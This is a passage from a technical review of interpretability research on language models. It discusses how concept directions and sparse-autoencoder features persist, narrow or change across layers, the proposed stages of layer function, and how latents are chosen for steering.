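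If everything in the residual stream turns, we can learn little about a concept from the fact that it turns. Gangloff's results support this view. He built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from his pooled collection, and they turned as much between neighbouring layers as his real mathematical concepts did (a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90). For both kinds, the resemblance between a vector and its later versions decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff attributes the drift to the residual stream, not to the concepts.

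Gangloff measured how stable the relations between concepts were by correlating the similarities of every pair of concepts at one layer with those at another. The correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 from about a quarter of the way through the network to the second-to-last layer.

He then asked whether a single transformation could explain how all the concepts drift. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect vectors but leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. For a given pair of layers, Gangloff fitted such a map on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict where the other 25% would point at the later layer. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and actual directions for four models, next to a baseline that assumes the vectors do not move.

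| Distance between layers | With the shared map | Assuming no movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| 4 layers | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

The fit did not use the held-out concepts, which means that much of the change in their directions must be shared with the other concepts. Directions changed faster in some layers than in others. The layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth, and directions were more similar within a block than between blocks.

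Shared noise can make Gangloff's map, like the similarities, look better than it is, because the texts were the same at every layer. The vectors are also fairly noisy, with a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. A reliability of 1 would mean that two halves of the texts give the same vector.

Another of his results limits what we can conclude from the stable similarities. Simple statistics of the words in the texts reproduced the distances between mathematical concepts at least as well as the concept vectors did. The similarities may therefore be stable because every layer keeps information about which texts share vocabulary, rather than because the concepts keep the same meaning. The similarities also match only on average, so some concepts may change more than others.

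### Concept regions and settled directions

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) gives rotation a larger role. In this account, a model forms a concept over a stretch of layers, and the best layer for a probe is only a snapshot of that process. To find the stretch, Henry uses pairs of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that does not. At each layer, he divides the distance between the two groups' average activations by the spread within the groups. This score rises and falls with depth, and each stretch runs from one low point to the next, with a peak between them. Henry tracks seven concepts this way, including negation.

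The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, extends the method to 17 concepts in 29 models. It follows the direction from one group's average to the other's and calls the direction at a region's last layer "settled". The cosine between the directions at entry and exit averages 0.285 and is below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs. Henry concludes that concept directions rotate substantially while the model assembles the concept.

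This conclusion needs a control like Gangloff's, which the paper's two main checks on the directions don't provide. In one, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain a cosine as low as 0.285, although he measured the 0.970 at the peak layer, and estimates are noisier at entry. In the other check, he removed the concept's direction from the activations, which reduced the separation between the two groups by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. This shows that the direction carries the difference between the groups.

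Neither check shows how far a direction fitted to two arbitrary groups of sentences would turn over the same layers, but a rough estimate is possible. Each concept has an average of 2.21 regions, which together span the whole depth of the model, so a region in a 32-layer model would be about 14 layers long. Gangloff's vectors lost their resemblance over 10 or 11 layers, and most of the risk-taking directions were near the random level after eight. A cosine of 0.285 across 14 layers is therefore about what general drift would produce. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and vectors, but the figure alone is not evidence that a concept is being constructed. The average cosine also depends on where the method draws the boundaries. Longer regions tend to have lower cosines, with a correlation of −0.53, and Henry acknowledges that other detection settings would change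 the average even if the model stayed the same.

The "settled" direction can still change in the next layer. Where another layer followed the region, the direction in that layer had an average cosine of 0.828 with the settled one. This change is smaller than the average change per layer inside the regions, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7, but no smaller than the ordinary drift between neighbouring layers in Gangloff's models. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists to the output.

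Settling doesn't seem to make a layer special either. Removing the settled direction just past each region suppressed the concept more than removing the direction at the peak in 69.2% of cases. Henry attributes this advantage to depth, since the layer just past the region is deeper than the peak. When he compared it with layers of similar depth chosen without regard to settling, removing the direction just past the region suppressed the concept more in 53.3% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

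*Geometric Evolution Maps* is further limited for negation because it ignores the sign of every cosine, so a direction that reversed completely between two layers would count as unmoved.

### Using a direction at another layer

A steering vector from one layer can still work at another, despite drift. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, used prompts containing a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and looked for SAE latents that would make the model answer from the passage. In Gemma-2-9B, a latent at layer 28 strongly had this effect, and adding its decoder direction at earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it at layer 28.

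This is probably because the residual stream carries an added vector forward, so the layers that respond to it receive it even when it is added at an earlier layer. The earlier layers need not use that direction. When Zhang and colleagues looked for the most similar latents at other layers, both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fade with distance from layer 28. They estimate that the pattern forms and acts mainly in layers 26 to 29. This evidence concerns one latent in one model, but the reasoning applies to any vector that the intervening layers leave unchanged.

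A probe fitted at layer 28 works at layer 20 only if the information is already there and lies along the same direction. It works at layers after 28 only if enough of the component along that direction remains and other features do not obscure it.

Drift alone is therefore a reason to retest a direction before using it at another layer, and perhaps to refit it or convert it with a map fitted on other concepts, but it doesn't show that the feature's meaning has changed. Suppose a researcher finds that a negation direction has turned by 50 degrees between layers 10 and 14. If a map fitted on unrelated concepts predicts the new direction to within sampling error, the negation direction has merely turned along with the others. If the error is larger, the difference may reflect a change specific to negation, and the researcher can check whether the inputs that activate the feature, or its effects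 on the output, have changed.

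## Features that persist, narrow, combine or disappear

To check whether the inputs that activate a feature have changed, a researcher first has to find its counterpart in the next layer's dictionary. A widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model, has 24,576 latents per layer, so there are about 600 million possible pairs between any two neighbouring layers. Some methods match latents that are active on the same tokens, and others match latents with similar weights. The two approaches give different estimates of how many features persist from one layer to the next.

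### Latents that are active together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and scored every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. For three of their four scores, a latent counts as active on a token if it reaches at least 20% of its highest activation:

```
Jaccard similarity = tokens where both are active / tokens where at least one is
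sufficiency        = tokens where both are active / tokens where the earlier one is
necessity          = tokens where both are active / tokens where the later one is
```

Suppose an earlier latent is active on 100 tokens and a later one is active on 25 of those tokens and no others. Their Jaccard similarity is 25/100, or 0.25, so they are clearly not the same. Sufficiency is also 0.25, but necessity is 1 because the later latent is never active without the earlier one, as expected when a feature narrows. If the feature had broadened from 25 tokens to 100, the Jaccard similarity would still be 0.25, but sufficiency would be 1 and necessity 0.25.

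The fourth score, the Pearson correlation, also accounts for activation strength and equals 1 when the activations rise and fall together linearly. Balcells and colleagues call a latent "passed through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by judging whether the labels of random pairs meant the same thing. By this measure, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do in the later layers.

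A correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement. If each latent in the example has a constant strength whenever it activates, their correlation over a large text sample is about 0.5. To reach 0.95, the later latent would have to activate on about 90 of the 100 tokens. A feature that narrows therefore usually counts as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

Some latents have close matches across many layers. Balcells and colleagues found a chain of latents for panic, one in each layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between consecutive layers. GPT-3.5's labels for these latents vary much more than their activations, and include "instances of the word 'panic'" at layer 2 and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" at layer 4. Someone with only the labels might conclude that a feature for a word had turned into one for an emotion. In other pairs, one label was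 wrong. For example, a layer-0 latent labelled as being about padding or cushioning actually responds to the words "pad" and "pads", as its close match in layer 1 helped to reveal.

Necessity and sufficiency scores also identify latents that seem to combine earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for mentions of Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 latents are too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. Two layer-0 latents respond to "Life" in different kinds of names, such as those of organisations and "Half-Life". A layer-1 latent for "Life" is almost always active when either of them is, which resembles a logical OR. The scores in these examples are at least 0.999, but they establish only half of each logical relation. The two layer-1 place latents could both be active without the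 Estonia latent, and the layer-1 "Life" latent could be active when neither layer-0 latent is.

The clearest case of narrowing is the word "evidence". Latent 24349 at layer 2 is active on the word in court cases, discussions of economic causes and reports of scientific data. By layer 4, latent 8314 is active on evidence in court. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a short summary by the same team, describes the later latents as detecting "evidence" in mutually exclusive contexts. "Special" narrows similarly, from a general latent at layer 5 to one at layer 7 for its use in the titles of law-enforcement officials.

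As with feature splitting, the narrowing may come from the dictionaries rather than the model. A probe trained to separate legal from scientific evidence at layer 2 would help settle this, but the team didn't train one. They tested whether the links are causal by setting an earlier latent to zero and measuring how much the later one changed. The change was larger on average for pairs with higher scores, though the relationship was weak. This test also misses redundant causes. If either "Life" latent is enough to activate the later one, removing just one may change nothing.

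### Matching weights one to one

Comparing weights avoids the need to run any text through the model. SAE Match, the method that Balagansky and colleagues developed, first has to deal with a difference in scale. In Gemma 2 2B, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, while the SAEs' decoder directions stay about the same length. The growth shows up in the activation thresholds instead. The SAEs they used, from Gemma Scope, have about 16,000 latents per layer, each with a learned threshold θ below which its activation is set to zero. SAE Match folds this threshold into the weights:

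```
new encoder direction and offset  =  old ones / θ
new decoder direction             =  old one × θ
new threshold                     =  1
```

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4, a decoder direction of length 1 and an activation of 6, so it contributes a vector of length 6. After folding, its activation is 1.5 and its decoder direction has length 4, so the contribution still has length 6. The SAE's output is unchanged, but the weights now reflect the scale at which each latent activates.

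The method then pairs each latent in one layer with exactly one in the other, minimising the total squared difference between the paired latents' weights. Balagansky and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the labels of paired latents about 1,600 times and rate them as the same, possibly the same or different. It rated almost no pairs as the same before layer 10, but the proportion rose after that. Matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed fairly similar in meaning for about five layers.

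The poor result in the early layers may come partly from the SAEs. Their average number of active latents per token fluctuates between 59 and 141 over layers 0 to 5, then stays around 70 to 80 until the last layer. With SAEs chosen to have more even numbers of active latents, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better.

They also used the matching to skip a layer. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, replaced each latent with its match in the next layer, and decoded the result as the next layer's residual stream. From layer 10 onwards, the model performed only slightly worse. However, the SAE's reconstruction of the earlier vector, reused without any matching, explained the next layer's activations at least as well. The loss may therefore be small mostly because a single layer changes the residual stream so little.

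One-to-one matching also gives a partner to latents that have no real counterpart. If a general "evidence" latent is replaced by one latent for evidence in court and another for evidence in science, only one of them can be matched with it, and the other is matched with whatever latent is left over. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one. A large difference in weights can reveal a false match, as it did between layers 19 and 20, but the typical difference varies between layers, so no single cutoff works throughout the model.

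### Tracing a latent back to its sources

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they look for the latent with the most similar decoder direction in three other places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention and the output of its MLP. Several later latents can share one predecessor. The cosines suggest where a latent came from:

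| Cosine with the previous residual stream | Cosine with attention or MLP output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried forward |
| high | high | carried forward and modified |
| low | high | newly created in this layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

Linking the best matches from layer to layer produces a *feature-flow graph*. Laptev and colleagues did most of their work on the same model as SAE Match, Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of the same size. In a comparison between layers 14 and 15, choosing the match with the highest cosine similarity predicted the later layer's activations better than one-to-one matching did.

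Laptev and colleagues tested whether the matches reflected more than similar weights by checking whether a latent's predecessors were active on the same token. Most often, none were, which they suggest may be due to sporadic activations or matching errors. Among latents with active predecessors, the share with one only in the previous residual stream grew from about layer 16, while the share with one only in the MLP fell after layer 18. The later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

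They also removed predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing the best match switched off the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five most similar candidates, so cosine similarity carries causal information. But when a latent had predecessors in several places, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off, and it often remained active even then.

One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs starts from latent 14548 at layer 24, whose label is about particle physics and Standard Model parameters, and traces its matches back through earlier layers. The match at layer 6 is labelled as dark-matter detection and experimental setups, and the labels from layers 7 to 16 are mostly about measurements, experiments and data. At layer 17, the label changes to gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces, and their interactions. They describe the later part of the graph as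 more theoretical and less about measurement.

The MLP seems to contribute at layers 7 and 17. The layer-7 latent has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its match at layer 6. The layer-17 latent has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with an MLP latent about gauge theories and 0.48 with its match at layer 16. Laptev and colleagues interpret both as cases where the MLP added new content to an existing feature.

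Cosines this low make it doubtful that the graph follows a single feature. In one of their steering experiments, the same team cut a graph wherever the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, and that rule would cut this one at both points. The labels also don't change cleanly, since measurements appear again in those at layers 19 and 25. The graph could equally show a feature for experimental physics that gives way to a separate feature for theory. Telling the two possibilities apart would require evidence about inputs, such as whether the layer-16 and layer-17 latents are active on the same passages.

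Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a layer-12 latent labelled as being about London made the model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. Another graph may help to explain why, as it shows that the latent's matches in earlier layers are about fashion.

### One dictionary for all layers

The multi-layer SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained needs no matching of features between layers, because a latent has the same index and direction at every layer. For a given token, latents did not stay on from layer to layer, although the researchers had expected them to. The team measured this by treating a latent's activations as a distribution over layers and calculating its variance.

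Pooling many tokens can make a latent seem to persist across layers when it rarely does so on any one token. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 2 for half of its tokens and only at layer 6 for the other half, always equally strongly. The layer at which it is active has a mean of 4 and a variance of 4 over all tokens, but a variance of 0 for any single token. If the latent were instead active equally strongly at both layers for every token, the variance would be 4 in both cases. In the Pythia models, the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens, so real latents were much closer to the first pattern.

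The SAE's design may exaggerate this. It keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, so a latent can drop out because others have become stronger, even if the vector still has the same component along that latent's direction. Direction drift may also contribute, but correcting for it with the tuned lens raised the single-token share only somewhat.

### Links that decoder cosines miss

A latent's activation depends on its encoder direction, while the usual cosine similarity compares decoder directions. An earlier latent can therefore help activate a later one even if their decoder directions differ. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for such cases in Pythia-160M. They searched for triples of a latent in the residual stream after layer 7, a latent in the MLP output of layer 8 and a target latent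 in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution on tokens where it and the layer 7 latent were both active, and called the effect strong if the target's activation changed by at least two standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target, so a search with that cutoff would have missed them. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. Typically, the residual-stream latent was almost perpendicular to the target, and the MLP latent was only moderately aligned with it.

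There was a strong effect in 70.2% of the triples whose MLP latent and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. A high cosine is therefore good evidence of a link, although a low one is weak evidence that there is none.

Cosine similarity failed less severely in Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates between layers 21 and 22, and a cosine cutoff of 0.7 would have missed 53.6% of the strong effects. They do not yet know how far the result depends on the model, the layer or the type of SAE.

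The 88% figure largely excludes latents that the residual stream simply carries forward, because Droste and colleagues selected triples in which the MLP changed the target. One target can also appear in many triples. A "strong" effect may also be small compared with a latent's usual activation. In the Pythia SAEs, 100 of the 33,024 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If such a latent has strength 10 whenever it is active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.55, and two standard deviations are only 11% of its usual activation.

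### Dictionaries that differ by chance

Every method that links separate SAEs is also affected by differences between their training runs. Paulo and Belrose describe this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). When Suvorikova and colleagues changed only the random seed, a family-words latent matched imperfectly even within a single layer. A latent may therefore have no counterpart at the next layer because that layer's SAE did not happen to learn one.

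Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next SAE had simply failed to capture the features that seemed to disappear. If it had, those features should show up in the difference between the actual residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction. They looked in this error along the decoder directions of the latents that had disappeared and found no sign of them. This makes it less likely that the SAE missed the features, but it could still have captured the same information with a different set of latents.

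A same-layer baseline, like the one in Suvorikova and colleagues' experiment, would be a more direct control. If 30% of latents had no partner in that baseline, only the excess over 30% between neighbouring layers would be evidence of a change in the model. The published count for GPT-2 small doesn't include such a baseline, so it probably overstates how many features appear and disappear.

### Training the dictionaries to match

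*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains dictionaries so that the latents at one layer predict those at the next, instead of linking dictionaries that are already trained. In the first of two phases, each layer's dictionary learns to predict the next layer's residual stream, with 64 latents active per token. In the second, the limit falls to 32 and training proceeds backwards from the last layer, whose dictionary learns to preserve the model's output. At each earlier layer, the procedure decodes the active latents into a predicted residual stream, encodes that with the next layer's finished dictionary and compares the result with the latents that are active there.

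A latent can have several successors in the next layer. To measure how concentrated these links are, Kaneko and colleagues take the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the encoder direction of every latent in the next layer, then calculate the five strongest links' share of the total absolute value. In GPT-2 Large, this share was 54.5% with their method, 37.4% with crosscoders and 23.1% with ordinary SAEs. It was lowest, at 20.7%, when all layers had to share one encoder. Their method also had the highest share in the other seven models.

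These scores partly reflect what the training rewards. For more independent evidence, Kaneko and colleagues removed the most active latents and measured the effect on the model's output. Averaged over the eight models, the effect was 0.216, compared with 0.185 for the strongest competing method, an SAE trained to preserve the output.

In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it. Other latents for attribution merged, and one for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Separate SAEs with one-to-one matching would have misrepresented the split and the merger.

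This approach makes features easier to follow, but it is less suitable for estimating how many persist. Its training favours latents with predictable successors, so a large number of stable chains could result from the method. Kaneko and colleagues do not yet have complete causal traces of a feature through every layer, or human judgements of whether its meaning stays the same.

### How many features persist

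The most concrete estimate still comes from GPT-2 small. When persistence requires a correlation of at least 0.95, fewer than half of the latents persist from one layer to the next, and only about a fifth do in the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, both SAE Match and the feature-flow graphs suggest that latents persist more in the later layers than in the early ones.

Differences in the models' size and depth may explain part of the disagreement, but the tests also differ. A latent that narrows from all uses of "evidence" to its use in court would fail the correlation test, while a language model that compares the two labels might well rate them as the same. Uneven SAEs may also make the early layers of Gemma 2 2B look less stable than they are. Applying the correlation test to Gemma, with a same-layer baseline for each SAE, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

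An average across all latents also hides large differences between them. If half of the latents survived each step at random, only about 3% would last five steps. Yet Balcells and colleagues often found long chains with one closely matching latent per layer, like the one for panic. Persistence is probably concentrated in certain kinds of latents, especially those for particular words and names, which also dominated the closely matched pairs in the earlier comparison of labels. A latent that only records the word "not" could be among them, but the average gives little reason to expect that a latent representing what a sentence denies would persist too.

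## From reporting the input to producing the output

A latent that records the word "not" is useful early in a model, when little other information is available. At position 7 of the amphibian prompt, the first layer receives hardly more than the identity of the token "amphibian". The last layer's output at position 7 is used only to predict the next word, "is", because no attention layer follows to carry it to later positions. Information about amphibians therefore helps there only if it makes some next words more likely than others.

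Early latents should therefore mostly describe what the model has read, and late ones what it is about to write. But this argument covers only the first and last layers, so it doesn't establish where the change happens, how sudden it is or what the middle layers contain.

### Four proposed stages

In a study that many later ones refer to, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues skipped one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models retained 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at picking the next token, but skipping or moving the first layer was catastrophic. The last layers were also sensitive, while the middle layers tolerated both changes. An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found that only the first layer was crucial.

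Lad and colleagues suggested that layers differ in sensitivity because they do different work. They looked for signs of this in 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combining pieces of words and names into units | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building features that depend on context | Probes for word meaning work best, but the next word is still open |
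| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removing what would disturb the final prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The evidence for the second stage comes from comparing a probe with the logit lens. The probe classified whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined. At the layers where it peaked, the logit lens still gave many next tokens a similar probability. The models therefore seem to distinguish the meanings of a word well before they use that distinction to predict the next one.

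To study the later stages, the team multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary. A *prediction neuron* has a few strongly positive numbers, and a *suppression neuron* has a few strongly negative ones. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint and were most common at roughly 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Running a block of five layers twice made the final predictions more confident if the block came from the second half of the model.

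Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis with approximate boundaries. A single layer can take part in several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### How later work has changed the picture

Later evidence supports the first stage, although its length varies between models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used patching to locate where Llama-2-7B assembles English words from their pieces, and found a two-part process in layer 1. The same two parts appeared in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that encode word order by rotating the attention vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. A latent at layer 4 may therefore respond to word fragments in one model and to whole words in another.

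A layer's relative depth seems to matter more than its number. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) used linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one, and found that the layers that matched best were at the same relative depth. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contributed much less to the residual stream than those in the first, with a sharp transition between the halves. Skipping second-half layers also had a much smaller effect. These results are consistent with the second half mostly adjusting a prediction, but harder to reconcile with each further layer building more complex features. The study found no evidence that the models use extra depth to combine the intermediate results of multi-step questions.

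Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, question whether prediction starts only halfway through the layers. They read each layer of four models with the tuned lens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked next token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. About 80% of these early choices changed by the last layer, and the team describes them as statistical guesses that later layers refine. However, the tuned lens includes a learned constant for each layer, which could favour frequent words whatever the vector contains. The team checked the lens and concluded that its readings do reflect information in the early layers.

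In an experiment that doesn't need a lens, they gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D, and replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a different task, in which the model had to answer "positive" or "negative". After a replacement in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but after a replacement in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". So at an early layer, the layers that follow can still compute what kind of answer the question needs, while at a later layer the vector at the answer position already determines it.

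The layer where the change happens also depends on the word being predicted. Function words and punctuation reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When a factual answer had several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest.

The architecture does not dictate the stages either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that run the same block of layers several times. Most went through stages like those of ordinary models, but one, Huginn-0125, had no recognisable stages. In Ouro 2.6B, each half of the block went through the stages of a complete Llama model, probably because its developers had trained 24 layers and then duplicated them to make 48. A layer's role can reflect how the model was trained as well as the layer's place in the stack.

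### Scoring what a latent reads and what it writes

The stages describe whole layers, whereas *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each individual latent a score for each of the two roles. The paper defines an *input feature* as one that mainly captures a pattern in the text the model has read, and an *output feature* as one that mainly affects the tokens the model generates.

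Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens, which the researchers obtained by applying the logit lens to the latent's decoder direction. For the input score, they took up to 100 passages that strongly activate the latent and noted the token with the highest activation in each. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the latent's activation by ten times that of the most active latent. They then noted which token from the list ranked highest among the model's predictions.

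```
input score   = share of the most activating tokens that are on the list

P             = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability
                for the highest-ranked token on the list
output score  = P with the latent pushed − P without
```

Suppose a push raises a token's probability from almost zero to 0.8 and makes it the top prediction. The output score is then just under 0.8. Rank hardly affects the score, because even at rank 100, where a token's probability cannot exceed 1%, the rank factor is 0.9996 in Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In practice, the output score is therefore the gain in probability of the most successful token on the list.

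Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 in total), using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

The team's two main examples show the difference in generated text. Latent 9508 at layer 8 has a list of variants of "primary", and its input score is 0.822, so the most activating token was on the list in about four out of five passages. Its output score is only 0.000005. The researchers amplified the latent while the model continued the prompt "She saw a". Moderate amplification produced a sentence about a teacher. Strong amplification made the model repeat the word "school", with an occasional "primary school". The latent made the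 model continue as though it had just read "primary", after which "school" is a likely next word.

The list for latent 8827 at layer 22 consists of variants of "hair". The latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. With a suitable push, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but with too strong a push it repeated "hair". The first latent does not make the model write "primary", though someone who saw only the two lists would probably label the latents "primary" and "hair" and expect each to make the model write its word.

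A few latents scored high on both measures, but this doesn't always mean that they have both roles. For example, latent 6820 at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and the top token on its list is "contact". When the researchers pushed it, the model wrote "lenses" again and again. "Lenses" is further down the same list, so it counts towards the output score, but the behaviour is the same as with "primary" and "school". More generally, latents with high input scores tended to make the model write words that often occur next to their top token. Latents that have both roles are probably rarer than latents that score high on both measures.

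### Choosing latents for steering

If the scores measure real roles, latents with high output scores should be better for steering. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations for each latent and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in each. Across all latents, the average count was about 0.5 to 0.6. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, it rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference.

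Depth explains part of this gain. Latents from the later layers already averaged about 0.8 before any selection by score. Selecting by score raised that average to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the score adds information beyond the layer alone. The test is somewhat circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids this problem. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is the overall score. The SAE latents came from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

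| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

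Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE results. But their own run without selection also scored higher than the original, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the ratings are unstable. Compared with that run, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The average with selection also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, whereas the averages for the other methods include all the concepts. SAE latents can evidently steer much better than they did in AxBench, but selecting them by output score accounts for only part of the improvement.

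Newer results are consistent with this. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users of Stack Exchange forums give their posts. A latent gets the label "baseball" if it is active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few in other posts. With these labels, steering did about as well as LoRA for several forums, though still not as well as prompting. The pipeline also discarded latents with low output scores, but skipping this step reduced performance only modestly.

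This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who concluded that activations are little help in identifying which latents are good for steering. The kind of latent may explain the difference. A latent for a topic such as baseball is active throughout a text on that topic, where the words already read and the words likely to follow both concern baseball. A latent for the word "primary" is active at a single token, and the next word is usually a different one. What activates a latent would then be a good guide to its effect for topic latents, but a poor one for single-word latents.

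Activation statistics are an imperfect way to choose latents for steering, even for broader goals. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with many latents at once. The usual method picks the latents whose activity differs most between examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. When they replaced half of the top 100 latents with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting sets worked better than the original 100. Adding latents with directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones brought consistent but mostly small gains. In Llama-2-7B, for instance, it raised one method's success rate at changing sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7%.

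### What the logit lens can miss

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores depend on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers. If the lens produces a meaningless list, a latent will get a low input score however closely it tracks the input. It will also get a low output score, because the researchers look only for words on the list. They respond that many early latents have coherent lists. For example, a latent at layer 1 has a list that includes "cleared", "clearing" and "clearance", and it is most active on "cleared" and "clearing". Such matches would be very unlikely if the lists were noise.

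This is a good answer for latents with high input scores, but it may not apply to other models. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into scores for tokens, so an early latent that points along the embedding of "primary" will have "primary" at the top of its list. Pythia uses two separate matrices, so a similar latent might have an unreadable list and a low input score. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models and acknowledge that the result needs checking on other models.

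The answer is also of little help with latents that have low scores. The tourism latent described earlier could have a low input score simply because the words that activate it are not the ones it promotes. A latent may also raise the probability of a word indirectly, by activating latents in later layers. If that word isn't on its list, the output score doesn't capture the effect. The method Lad and colleagues used to identify prediction neurons has a similar weakness, since it relies on the neurons' direct connection to the output matrix. Both methods are therefore more likely to find output roles late in the model.

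The patching experiment on multiple-choice questions shows a similar shift from input to output without using the logit lens, so the evidence for the general shift does not come from the lens alone. Conclusions about the middle layers depend more on the lens, and low scores there could mean either that latents have some third role or that the lens cannot decode them.

### What the middle layers do

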